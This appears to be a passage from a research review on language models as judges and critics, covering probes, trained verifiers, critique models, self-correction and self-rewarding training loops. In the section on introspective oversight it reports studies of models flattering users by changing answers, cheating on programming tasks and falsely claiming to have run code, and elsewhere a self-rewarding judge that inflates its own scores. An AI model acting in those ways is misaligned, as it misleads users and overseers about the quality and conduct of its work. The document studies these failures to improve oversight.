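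These experiments added human judgments without changing the weights. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compared that approach with fine-tuning, using the same number of labels for each. The alternative to fine-tuning leaves the judge unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers the judge computes internally while it processes two answers. The probe learns from human labels which patterns in those numbers go with the preferred answer.

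They first tested probes on LLMBar, a set of comparisons in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The verdicts of 50 open models matched the human labels 46% of the time after averaging over both orders of the answers, while probes on the same models matched them 85% of the time. The models therefore contained useful information that their verdicts didn't reflect, which is consistent with the prompt failing to elicit it.

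The gap somewhat overstates the probes' advantage, because the better answer in LLMBar is usually shorter, and a classifier that looked only at length scored 80%. With the influence of length and eight other surface features removed, the probes still scored 69%, compared with 51% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The advantage was also much smaller on most other benchmarks. The probes beat the averaged verdicts by 22 points on a second benchmark where length strongly predicted the label, but by an average of only two or three points on the other six. On two sets of single answers scored against a rubric, the probes gave no advantage.

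In the comparison with equal numbers of labels, the judges' original verdicts were right 55% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the probes and 72% for the same judges after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The probes achieved about half the gain of fine-tuning without changing the judge. On LLMBar they achieved three-quarters of it, raising accuracy from 44% to 77%, while fine-tuning raised it to 88%. The caution about length applies to both methods on LLMBar.

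Fine-tuning can also make a judge worse. When Mukherjee and Sitaram updated all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on 3,349 labels, its accuracy fell from 70% to 66%, while a probe trained on the same labels reached 75%. The model's accuracy dropped from 72% to 57% on safety questions but rose by 2.5 points on everything else. It mainly learned to answer in the required format, which it did every time after training and almost never before. The researchers used a standard training recipe without adjusting it, so a more careful attempt might have avoided the loss.

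These experiments support some kind of training, since even the probes and soft prompts had to learn from labels. They give weaker support to the idea that the model's own weights need to change. The best evidence for that idea is that LoRA did better than the probes with the same labels.

### Trained verifiers and majority vote

When answers are either right or wrong, a program can label the training data, and majority vote is the baseline to beat. Garg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to judge solutions it had written itself. Their main mathematics set had 3,634 pairs of solutions to only 628 problems. Before training, the model rated almost every solution highly. Training made it much better at noticing when both solutions in a pair were wrong. Majority voting would pick the wrong answer if both made the same mistake.

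At test time, the writer produces two solutions and the verifier rates them. If the verifier rejects both, the writer tries again, up to a set number of attempts. On competition mathematics, this method beat majority vote when few attempts were allowed and roughly equalled it when many were, while using fewer tokens. With the larger Qwen3-32B as the writer, it reached 77% on the 2025 AIME using three-quarters of the tokens that majority vote needed.

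A verifier could do well here just by being better at solving the problems, which is the concern behind *Selecting or Solving?*. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the trained verifier's judging improved much more than its solving. On single attempts at two years of the AIME, it solved 78% and 68% of the problems, compared with 77% and 66% for the original Qwen3-8B.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* shows more clearly when a trained verifier adds something to a vote. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the answers, and a copy of it trained with LoRA was the verifier. The verifier computes how probable the first model's reasoning is, given the question and the answer. It was trained to give higher probabilities to reasoning that led to correct answers than to reasoning that led to wrong ones. The table compares the verifier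 with the vote on questions whose 32 samples included both right and wrong answers.

| Questions | Number | Trained verifier (% correct) | Majority vote (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, all | 3,483 | 96.9 | 75.3 |
| Countdown, correct samples in the minority | 1,387 | 92.9 | 38.8 |
| Countdown, correct samples in the majority | 2,096 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| GSM8K, all | 472 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| GSM8K, correct samples in the minority | 141 | 38.3 | 19.3 |
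| GSM8K, correct samples in the majority | 331 | 92.7 | 99.7 |

On the number puzzle Countdown, the verifier did far better than the vote, needing an average of about two samples to match the vote's result with 32. On the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, the one-point difference could be due to chance. Compared with the vote, the verifier gained about 27 questions where most samples were wrong and lost about 23 where most were right.

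The Countdown result is of limited use because a short program can check whether the answer, an arithmetic expression, reaches the target. The expression also shows how the writer solved the puzzle, whereas a GSM8K answer is a single number that many lines of faulty reasoning could produce. GSM8K is therefore the better guide to problems where people would need a judge, and training added almost nothing there. The experiment also had no prompted judge, so it can't show whether training beat prompting.

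### Judging outside the training data

The clearest evidence that training can narrow a judge's abilities comes from Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*. They fine-tuned two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque, on translations of a large set of responses scored by GPT models, so this training added no human judgments. They then tested the models on RECON, which a GPT model had also scored, and on FLASK, which people had scored. The table shows correlations with those scores in English.

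| Judge | RECON, prompted | RECON, fine-tuned | FLASK, prompted | FLASK, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Both models improved on RECON, which resembled the training data. On FLASK, the small model improved a little, while the large one got considerably worse. The large model also got worse in Spanish and Basque. Some of its exact figures differ between the paper's tables, but its FLASK score drops in all of them.

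Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the small model had more to learn because it lacked the ability to judge, while the large one already judged fairly well and learned to score too high. With each round of training, the 70B model gave more responses the maximum score. Its agreement with people fell most on logic and factual accuracy and rose slightly on conciseness and readability. The training would have appeared to work if the model had been tested only on RECON.

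Training on human ratings can transfer better. Janusko and colleagues tested the vectors trained to rate toxicity in shopping chats on ToxiGen, a set of short texts, many of them hateful. Agreement improved for all four models. The highest alpha was 0.62, which is respectable for such a different kind of text but lower than on the chats.

A high score on a broad benchmark doesn't guarantee transfer to other tasks either. The Skywork reward model in the Writing Quality table scores 93% on RewardBench, a standard reward-model test whose tasks include instruction following and safety. It scores 60.5% on writing, and only 34% on Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts. Ying and colleagues think that such models mainly learn to spot objective errors. That would explain why the models struggle when neither text has such errors, but not why one scores well below chance.

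A trained judge also reflects the tastes and limits of whoever supplied its labels. ModernBERT was trained on the judgments of professional editors, and it did no better than chance at predicting ordinary users' votes on LM Arena. Prompted models did slightly better, with 55% to 60% accuracy. The users may have wanted something different from the editors, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that ModernBERT judged badly. But a company that wants to please those users would have little reason to choose it.

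Chakrabarty and colleagues realised that a judge trained on edited machine text had seen little really good writing, so they added 180 paragraphs by human authors. They set the scores themselves, giving every paragraph by an award-winning author a 10 and every one by a student writer a 7.5. The retrained judge then gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models working from only a brief outline between 4.8 and 6.6. The difference may well be real, but the judge had been trained on labels that already put award-winning authors ahead.

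Prompted models have meanwhile improved without this training. On FLASK, GPT-5.2 with a prompt had a correlation of 0.68 with human scores in English, well above both versions of Latxa 70B and far above Prometheus 2, an open model built for judging, which reached 0.48. On RECON, GPT-5.2 and the fine-tuned Latxa 8B both reached 0.84 in English. In Basque, Latxa 8B reached 0.81 and GPT-5.2 reached 0.70, so task-specific training can still help where general models are weaker or too expensive. The prompted models on the two writing benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and a current model might close much of the remaining gap on the experts' edits.

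## Experiments on finding and explaining flaws

A judge can give a poor summary a low score without being able to explain what is wrong with it, and can also write a plausible criticism of a good one, so researchers have tested critique separately from scoring. In early experiments at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) fine-tuned language models to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The same models also learned to predict whether a summary had flaws, to critique it, to predict whether a critique was helpful, and to rewrite the summary with or without a critique. In one case, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique correctly identified the setting as a video game. Because the same weights did all these tasks, whatever a model had learned about writing summaries was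 also available when it critiqued them.

In the main experiment, people looked for flaws in summaries and reported about 50% more when they could see up to eight of the model's critiques. Since people might accept bad criticisms when a model offers them, the researchers also had some labelers write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Other labelers found that flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% of the time with them. The people who wrote the summaries considered 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest, though many were minor.

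People rated critiques from the fine-tuned model helpful more often than those from a prompted assistant built on the same pretrained model, but less often than critiques written by people. The prompted assistant's critiques were still better than the researchers had expected from a model not trained on the task.

The models also revised their own summaries, but only the large ones improved them. Critiques led to better revisions than a plain request for improvement only when the model sampled several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Sampling eight revisions without any critique and keeping the best-rated one seemed to work at least as well, so the critiques added little.

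### Flaws that models detect but don't describe

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well the models generate summaries, discriminate between good and bad ones, and critique them. To put these abilities on one scale, they measured the quality of the summary that each one yields:

- G is the average quality of one sample.
- D is the average quality of the sample that the model rates less likely to have flaws, out of two.
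- C is the average quality of the sample with the less serious critique, out of two. The model writes one critique of each sample, and a person decides whether it is valid and how serious the flaw is.

Suppose a random summary is flawless 30% of the time, the better-rated of two 40% of the time, and the one with the milder critique 36% of the time. Choosing by rating then improves on random choice by ten percentage points, and choosing by critique improves on it by six. The four-point difference, D − C, measures the part of the model's judgment that its critiques don't convey.

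On summaries, this difference was positive and stayed about the same as models got larger. On tasks with answers that a program could check, it was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for addition and reading comprehension. The positive difference on summaries is more convincing because the measure favours critiquing: a person or program discards invalid critiques, while nothing corrects a bad rating. A model can therefore improve its critiquing score by guessing when there are few possible flaws, as when an answer covers only two reading questions.

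If a model's ratings reflect flaws that its critiques leave out, a person who supervises it by reading only the critiques will approve some answers that the model itself rates poorly. But a low rating doesn't prove that the model has identified a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues note that a rating can depend on writing style, such as the habits of a labeler whose summaries often had problems. Such a cue helps the model choose between summaries but gives it nothing specific to criticise. The experiments used only supervised training on human-written critiques, so they left open whether other training could help the model express more of its judgment in words.

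*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a result that may be related. Researchers inserted arithmetic errors into the working of reasoning models. Some errors carried through to the intermediate conclusions, yet the models still gave the right final answer without mentioning a mistake. The models may have detected the error without stating it, or the final answer may not have depended on the written steps.

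### Prompted self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can use their own critiques to fix wrong answers. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on grade-school maths (GSM8K) and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

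| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier studies reported large gains from the same procedure, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. This is weak evidence of self-critique, because a model could also improve on a multiple-choice test by picking another option each time its answer is marked wrong.

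None of the prompts raised accuracy, but some lowered it more than others. After one review, Llama 2 lost 18.5 points on GSM8K when told to report any serious problems, but only four when told to verify its answer and explain. With the second prompt, GPT-4 Turbo answered just one fewer of 200 questions correctly. Asking a model for problems seems to make it report some, whether or not they exist.

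Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In an earlier study of a constrained writing task, self-correction had raised the score from 44 to 67. When the researchers put the full requirements in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 82, and self-correction lowered the score to 75. One round of self-correction also takes three model calls. A majority vote over three answers takes the same number, and it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%.

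These are old models, and accuracy after a review doesn't separate a failure to find errors from a failure to fix them.

### Finding an error and repairing it

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. Google's PaLM 2 solved problems step by step in five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and the researchers marked the first mistake, if any, in each of 2,186 solutions. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five prompted models, located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, 52.9% of the time.

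Checking each step separately led to more false alarms than checking the whole solution at once, and reasoning about each step led to still more. This is hard to avoid because false alarms accumulate across steps. A judge that wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps will object to at least one step in 40% of flawless ten-step solutions.

To test repair, the researchers removed the mistaken step and had PaLM 2 write a different one and continue. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted from a random step. The repair also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main obstacle. Finding them is clearly an obstacle, but the title's claim that models can correct errors seems too strong, since most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model restarted from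 the mistaken step.

They also fine-tuned a smaller version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes, each time training it on four of the tasks and testing it on the fifth. It beat the larger, prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks. When tracking shuffled objects, for example, it located 38% of the mistakes, compared with 18% for the prompted model. The skill carried over to new tasks to some extent. But GPT-4, prompted to check step by step, did better than the trained model on all five, and the trained model fell short of the 60% to 70% accuracy at which repair would do more good than harm on most tasks.

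### OpenAI's code critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to critique programs. It started from the same model as the versions of ChatGPT used for comparison, so it was nearly a copy of the model that wrote the programs, but with different training.

Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to add subtle bugs, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least some of the time. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, which they could check against the known bugs. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that scored well. Critics trained only on ratings of unaltered code did much worse, probably because the contractors agreed less about which critiques were good.

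CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than a prompted ChatGPT, and both caught many more than experienced contractors, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. The researchers extrapolated that matching the gain from CriticGPT's training would take about 30 times as much pretraining compute.

On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, CriticGPT without an extra search step raised fewer false complaints than the prompted ChatGPT but could be less thorough. However, ChatGPT had received more training overall, and CriticGPT was better on both counts than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. Training on critiques therefore helped with natural bugs too, but less clearly than with the inserted bugs, which resembled CriticGPT's training data.

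A critique that lists more problems is more likely to contain the real bug, and also more likely to contain an invented one. The search step lets the user set this balance. It generates 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + b × number of problems listed.

If one critique scores 2.0 and lists two problems, and another scores 1.7 and lists five, the first ranks higher when b is 0 and the second ranks higher when b is 0.2. McAleese and colleagues couldn't say which value of b would be best for training a model on the resulting human judgments, because testing each value would have cost too much.

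Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone. They reported fewer invented bugs than the critic, but more than contractors working without it. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had marked as flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read the critique found a substantial one 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters marked down 6% of such answers by a similar amount. The critic was therefore useful outside its training data, but about three-quarters of its reports didn't lead to a substantial change.

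The test programs were short, and a person had already caught each of the natural bugs. The study therefore did not show how well the critic would do on large projects or on natural bugs that people miss.

### Training with reference solutions

Critics can fail by approving wrong answers as well as by inventing flaws. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen2.5-72B often "rubber-stamped" wrong solutions to maths problems, approving one faulty step after another. To get better training examples, they gave the model a correct reference solution along with the solution to criticise. The model wrote a critique and a corrected solution, and they kept the example only if the model then judged its correction sound. They fine-tuned the model on 170,000 of these critiques with the reference solutions removed, so that it would learn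 to critique without them.

The next table shows how often the final answer was right after a critique and correction, averaged over eight sets of maths and science problems. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was not trained in this experiment.

| Solutions criticised | Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | Qwen2.5-72B, trained | o1-mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 39.7 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
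| Right and wrong solutions | 57.7 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B's own solutions | 61.7 | 62.9 | 65.8 |

Training helped least when the model criticised its own solutions, which is the case that matters for self-evaluation. The average gain was 1.2 points, but it falls to 0.2 points without one of the eight problem sets. The figures don't show how much criticism improved the solutions, because a critic that approved every solution would leave the writer's original accuracy unchanged.

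Training raised the average of the three rows from 53.0% to 58.3% with reference solutions, but only to 55.1% without them. Training on bugs the model had inserted itself lowered the average to 49.0%, because these bugs were mostly simple and repetitive. McAleese and colleagues had better results with inserted bugs, probably because people had written those bugs to be hard to find.

In Tang and colleagues' method, the critic's improvement depended on solutions from seven other models and on correct answers to sort them. They describe the method as working without external supervision, since nobody wrote critiques for it. Even with a correct solution in the prompt, models in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) had trouble locating the errors in students' solutions.

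### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models treat their own errors differently. He placed the same wrong solution either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue. He then computed

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 50% of the time when the error is in the user's message but only 20% of the time when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 60%, the relative drop in accuracy. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately.

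These models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't start checking. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced it by 76%, even though the tests were on maths and nearly all the examples were about other subjects. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Ordinary training data contains very few visible corrections, which Tsui considers the main cause of the blind spot.

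The blind spot is much smaller for errors that models made naturally. When Tsui took errors that a model had left uncorrected and presented them as the user's, the model caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. It may have missed the rest because of missing knowledge or some other failure. The large blind spot therefore applies mostly to planted errors, many of which the model would not have made. It also matters less for self-evaluation, because the prompt asks for a judgment and the model doesn't have to start checking unprompted.

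### False alarms in current models

Recent models can be very accurate at checking work that shows its steps. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested them on medical physics calculations, some with planted errors. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, caught at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of correct calculations. Most of the planted errors were large, so natural ones would probably be harder to catch. Most of the weaker models raised more false alarms when they saw only the result, and they generally got no better at telling correct calculations from incorrect ones.

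Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when errors are rare. At the rates above, a critic reviewing 100 calculations, 30 of them wrong, will raise about 29 correct alarms and three false ones. If only two are wrong, it will raise about two correct alarms and four false ones. As writers improve, critics need a lower false-alarm rate to keep the same share of their alarms correct.

Studies differ on whether critics mainly miss errors or invent them. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the best models made few mistakes when checking proofs, and missed flaws somewhat more often than they invented them. Some weaker models invented flaws more often, and DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of 300 proofs. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), prompted models tended to report errors too early in a solution, while process reward models, which are trained to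 score each step, tended to overlook errors. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always stop models from approving flawed work, and may sometimes make them more likely to do so.

The two kinds of mistake also seem to have different causes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined critics of solutions to ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. Critics that approved a wrong solution had nearly always adopted the proposed rule and followed the solver's worked examples without testing the rule on the remaining grid. Those that rejected a correct solution had usually argued at length for a slightly different, incorrect rule. A prompt that demands more checking might reduce the first kind of mistake, but longer reasoning won't necessarily help with the second.

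### Noticing errors while reasoning

Some systems prompt a model to state its confidence after every step so that it can go back when its confidence drops. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested this on maths problems that each of four open models solved only some of the time. After each step, the model gave a percentage for its confidence in that step and another for its confidence in all the work so far. Claude Opus 5.5, given a reference solution, then identified the first error in each failed attempt.

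The models' stated confidence hardly changed at the first error, where they were still 95.1% to 99.9% confident on average that everything so far was right. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's first errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models'. When a faulty step was compared with a correct one at the same position in a solution, confidence was lower for the faulty step 50% to 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. The step's number was a better guide than confidence to whether a mistake had been made, because later steps are more likely to follow one.

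Theron then replaced the stated percentages and let the models continue. The table shows how often they reached the right answer when the last step was wrong and when it was correct.

| Model | Wrong step, 95% stated | Wrong step, 10% stated | Correct step, 95% stated | Correct step, 10% stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
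| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

Stating doubt helped every model recover from errors but also made every model abandon some correct work. Llama gained 10.2 points when doubt was stated after a wrong step and lost 13.0 when it was stated after a correct one, so stating doubt is worthwhile only if at least 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0) = 56% of the doubted steps are wrong. The thresholds for the other models were between 36% and 67%. Tsui tested the word "Wait" only on wrong solutions, so his results don't measure the harm to correct ones.

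Theron concludes that detection is the bottleneck rather than repair, but the models were also poor at repair. They recovered at most 43% of the time even when the text stated that the last step contained an error. A written percentage may also miss some of what a model can detect, since judges tend to use only a few values. The four models have 7 to 15 billion parameters and no special training in long reasoning, so current frontier models may well do better.

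### Training models to report on their own behaviour

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning can improve a model's reports about itself. The researchers added a role called the observer to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about what the assistant has done or would do. Its training answers came largely from samples of the assistant's behavior, so the training added information about the model but no human ratings of its outputs.

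The tests covered behaviour such as changing an answer to please the user, cheating on a programming task or claiming to have run code. They measured how often each method gave a case of misbehaviour a higher score than a case without it. The untrained assistant, when asked directly, did this 77.6% of the time, and the trained observer did it 90.7% of the time. An assistant with similar training but no separate role reached 87.7%, so most of the improvement came from the training rather than the separate role.

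Two larger models from other families, trained on the observer's data, scored only 68.4% and 64.7%. The researchers take this as evidence that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's weights. That may be right, but an outside model without this training scored 82.8% just by reading the transcripts, so not sharing the weights can't be the only reason the two trained models did so badly.

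Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, are more doubtful about special access. In their benchmark, models predict, for example, how likely they are to answer a question correctly or whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that a misleading sentence would not affect their answer to a simple maths problem. The sentence changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten.

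Zeng and colleagues compare each model with a fixed guess, such as always predicting "no change", so that a model gets no credit for a default answer that happens to be right. Current models beat such guesses by a limited margin. Reinforcement learning improved the predictions of models from three families, but the gains didn't consistently depend on access to the model's own workings.

Both studies support training for self-reports, but neither closely tests choosing among outputs, because a model can accurately report that it never ran its code and still be unable to judge whether the code works.

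### Reliability by task and the effect on scores

Self-critique is probably most reliable on calculations and proofs, where the text contains steps to check, although the best results there come from tests that used planted errors or other writers' work. Models that critique code find many real bugs, but they also report enough false ones that a person or a test still has to confirm them. Critiques of summaries help readers more than they help the model revise its own text. Critiques are least useful for short answers to factual or common-sense questions, because the model can usually check such an answer only against the same knowledge that produced it.

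It is less clear whether writing a critique improves the score that follows. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had a model write critiques, filtered them for quality, and then trained the model to produce both critiques and scores. Its accuracy was 3.7% to 7.3% higher than that of standard reward models and prompted judges. The critiques may have improved the scores directly or helped the model learn more from its training data. The second explanation is plausible because Chakrabarty and colleagues' judge also improved when its training data included explanations.

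Chiang and Lee's results don't settle whether the content of a critique improves a prompted judge's scores, since explanations helped even when they came after the score. A better test would give the same judge its own critique, no critique, or a critique with an invented flaw, and compare the scores. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the invented flaw would make the scores much less accurate, at least with older models, because they often gave up correct answers after reviewing them.

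## Training loops that use the model's own judgment

A model's judgments can also become training data. In a self-training loop, the model answers each prompt several times and judges its answers. Training then makes answers like the ones it judged best more likely, and the updated model starts the next round. Unlike best-of-N, which uses each judgment once, a loop changes the model's weights, so the benefits and mistakes of its judgments carry over into later rounds.

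Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built the best-known early example on Llama 2 70B. In each self-judged round, the model wrote four answers to every prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point rubric. The researchers averaged the scores and paired the best answer with the worst, dropping the prompt if they tied. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the reward-model loss:

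loss = −log σ(β × (log change for the preferred answer − log change for the other)),

where the log change is log(new probability / old probability) and β sets how strongly the loss responds to it. With β at 0.1, as here, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the other's lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63. The loss depends on which answer won but not on the size of its lead, so a wrong verdict by a tenth of a point counts as much as a wrong verdict by three points.

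### The role of the seed data

Yuan and colleagues describe three rounds of training, of which only the last two used the model's own judgments. The first used 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, a model wrote evaluations of answers that people had ranked, and the researchers kept the evaluations whose scores matched the human ranking.

GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time after the first round, 15.4% after the second and 20.4% after the third. The model also became a better judge of answers that people had ranked:

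| Training so far | Pairs in the human order (%) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | 65.1 | 0.233 |
| With judging examples (round 1) | 78.7 | 0.253 |
| After one self-judged round (round 2) | 80.4 | 0.315 |
| After two self-judged rounds (round 3) | 81.7 | 0.324 |

The human judging examples produced 13.6 of the 16.6 points gained in pairwise accuracy, but the self-judged rounds produced more than three-quarters of the gain in tau. It is therefore hard to say how much the loop itself improved the judging. Ties are probably counted differently in the two measures, since without ties an accuracy of 78.7% would mean a tau of about 0.57.

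The judging examples helped the loop work. When the researchers left them out, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and most of the scores it did give were 4. Two rounds produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main experiment. The answers still improved, but much less than in the main experiment.

The win rates may exaggerate the improvement in writing, because the average answer more than doubled in length between the first and third rounds and model judges often favour longer answers. In a blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, the authors also preferred the later rounds, but length could have influenced them too. On grade-school maths, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two self-judged rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to this weakness in maths by having the model judge individual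 reasoning steps.

### Training the judge on its own verdicts

Yuan and colleagues' self-judged rounds trained the model only to write answers, so any gain in judging was a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds direct training for the judge. The model compares two of its own judgments of the same answer, picks the more accurate one, and trains on that choice. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B and first trained it on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. To keep answers from getting longer, they chose the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one.

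After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without judge training reached 35.5%. GPT-4 decided the winners in both cases.

The evidence that the judging improved is much weaker. On 170 pairs of answers by the original Llama model, the judge agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time before training and 57.4% after four rounds, a difference of two or three pairs. In another test, each judge picked its highest- and lowest-scoring answers out of seven, and GPT-4 compared the two. Agreement rose from 55.8% to 64.5%, but the loop without judge training reached 64.4%. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain later faded.

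Meanwhile, the judge's scores rose even for answers whose quality could not have changed. The researchers had successive versions of the judge score answers by the original Llama model, and the average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds of judge training. When two judgments gave an answer different scores, the model rated the one with the higher score as more accurate 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. Training on those choices raised the judge's scores further. The model's own scores would therefore have shown an improvement even if its answers had stayed the same.

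Scores this close to the maximum make it hard to tell good answers from better ones. The judge's fractional scores, such as 4.75, partly made up for this, although the instructions asked for whole numbers. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and say its growing biases held back further progress.

Mistakes that the writer and judge share do more damage, because the loop makes them more frequent. Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain a false claim that the judge always scores highest. When the loop keeps the highest-scoring of four answers, the claim appears in 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% of the preferred answers. If training then raises the claim's frequency to 10%, it will appear in 34% of the preferred answers in the next round. A proof by He and colleagues about training on majority votes describes a similar process for wrong answers that a model gives often.

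Other loops have got worse after a few rounds. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama 3 8B model trained on its own written verdicts had length-adjusted win rates of 20.3%, 21.8% and 16.9% in successive rounds. A second model, Zephyr 7B, declined after the first round. The researchers used the same prompts in every round and suspect that this contributed. That explanation fits the results of the meta-rewarding loop, which drew 5,000 prompts per round from a pool of 20,000 and was still improving in its fourth round, but the two experiments differed in many other ways.

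### The shortfall from perfect verdicts

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a loop loses by relying on the model's own verdicts. They used puzzles in which the solver has to work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Google's Gemma 3 4B wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. The researchers kept an answer only if at least 60% of the verdicts agreed that it was right or that it was wrong. They then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers with DPO.

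Training on puzzles with two or three people, using the model's own verdicts, raised accuracy on puzzles with up to eight people from 31.0% to 40.7%. Perfect verdicts from the known solutions raised it to 46.6%, so the model's own verdicts produced 62% of the possible gain. Adding a second stage with harder puzzles raised the two figures to 44.8% and 53.3%, and the share of the gain was again 62%. Qi and colleagues describe a gap of 8 to 13 points, but they compare both the single-stage and two-stage loops with the two-stage result from perfect verdicts. Comparing loops with the same number of stages gives a gap of six to nine points.

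The 62% doesn't seem to be a general rule. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 17.3% to 19.4% with its own verdicts and to 30.6% with perfect ones, so its own verdicts produced only about a sixth of the gain from perfect ones.

The researchers also tested the judges on 50 correct and 50 wrong answers to puzzles from the training set:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts right (%) |
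|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, before training | 26 | 21 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 4B, after one round | 31 | 9 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 1B, before training | 16 | 15 | 51 |
| Gemma 3 1B, after one round | 18 | 11 | 57 |

The 4B model improved mainly by rejecting more wrong answers. In the selection formula, the ratio t/f rose from 1.2 to 3.4. For a puzzle it solves 30% of the time, choosing among accepted answers would have given 35% accuracy before training and 60% afterwards. That is a large change, but the test was small, and the model may judge new puzzles less accurately than those in its training set.

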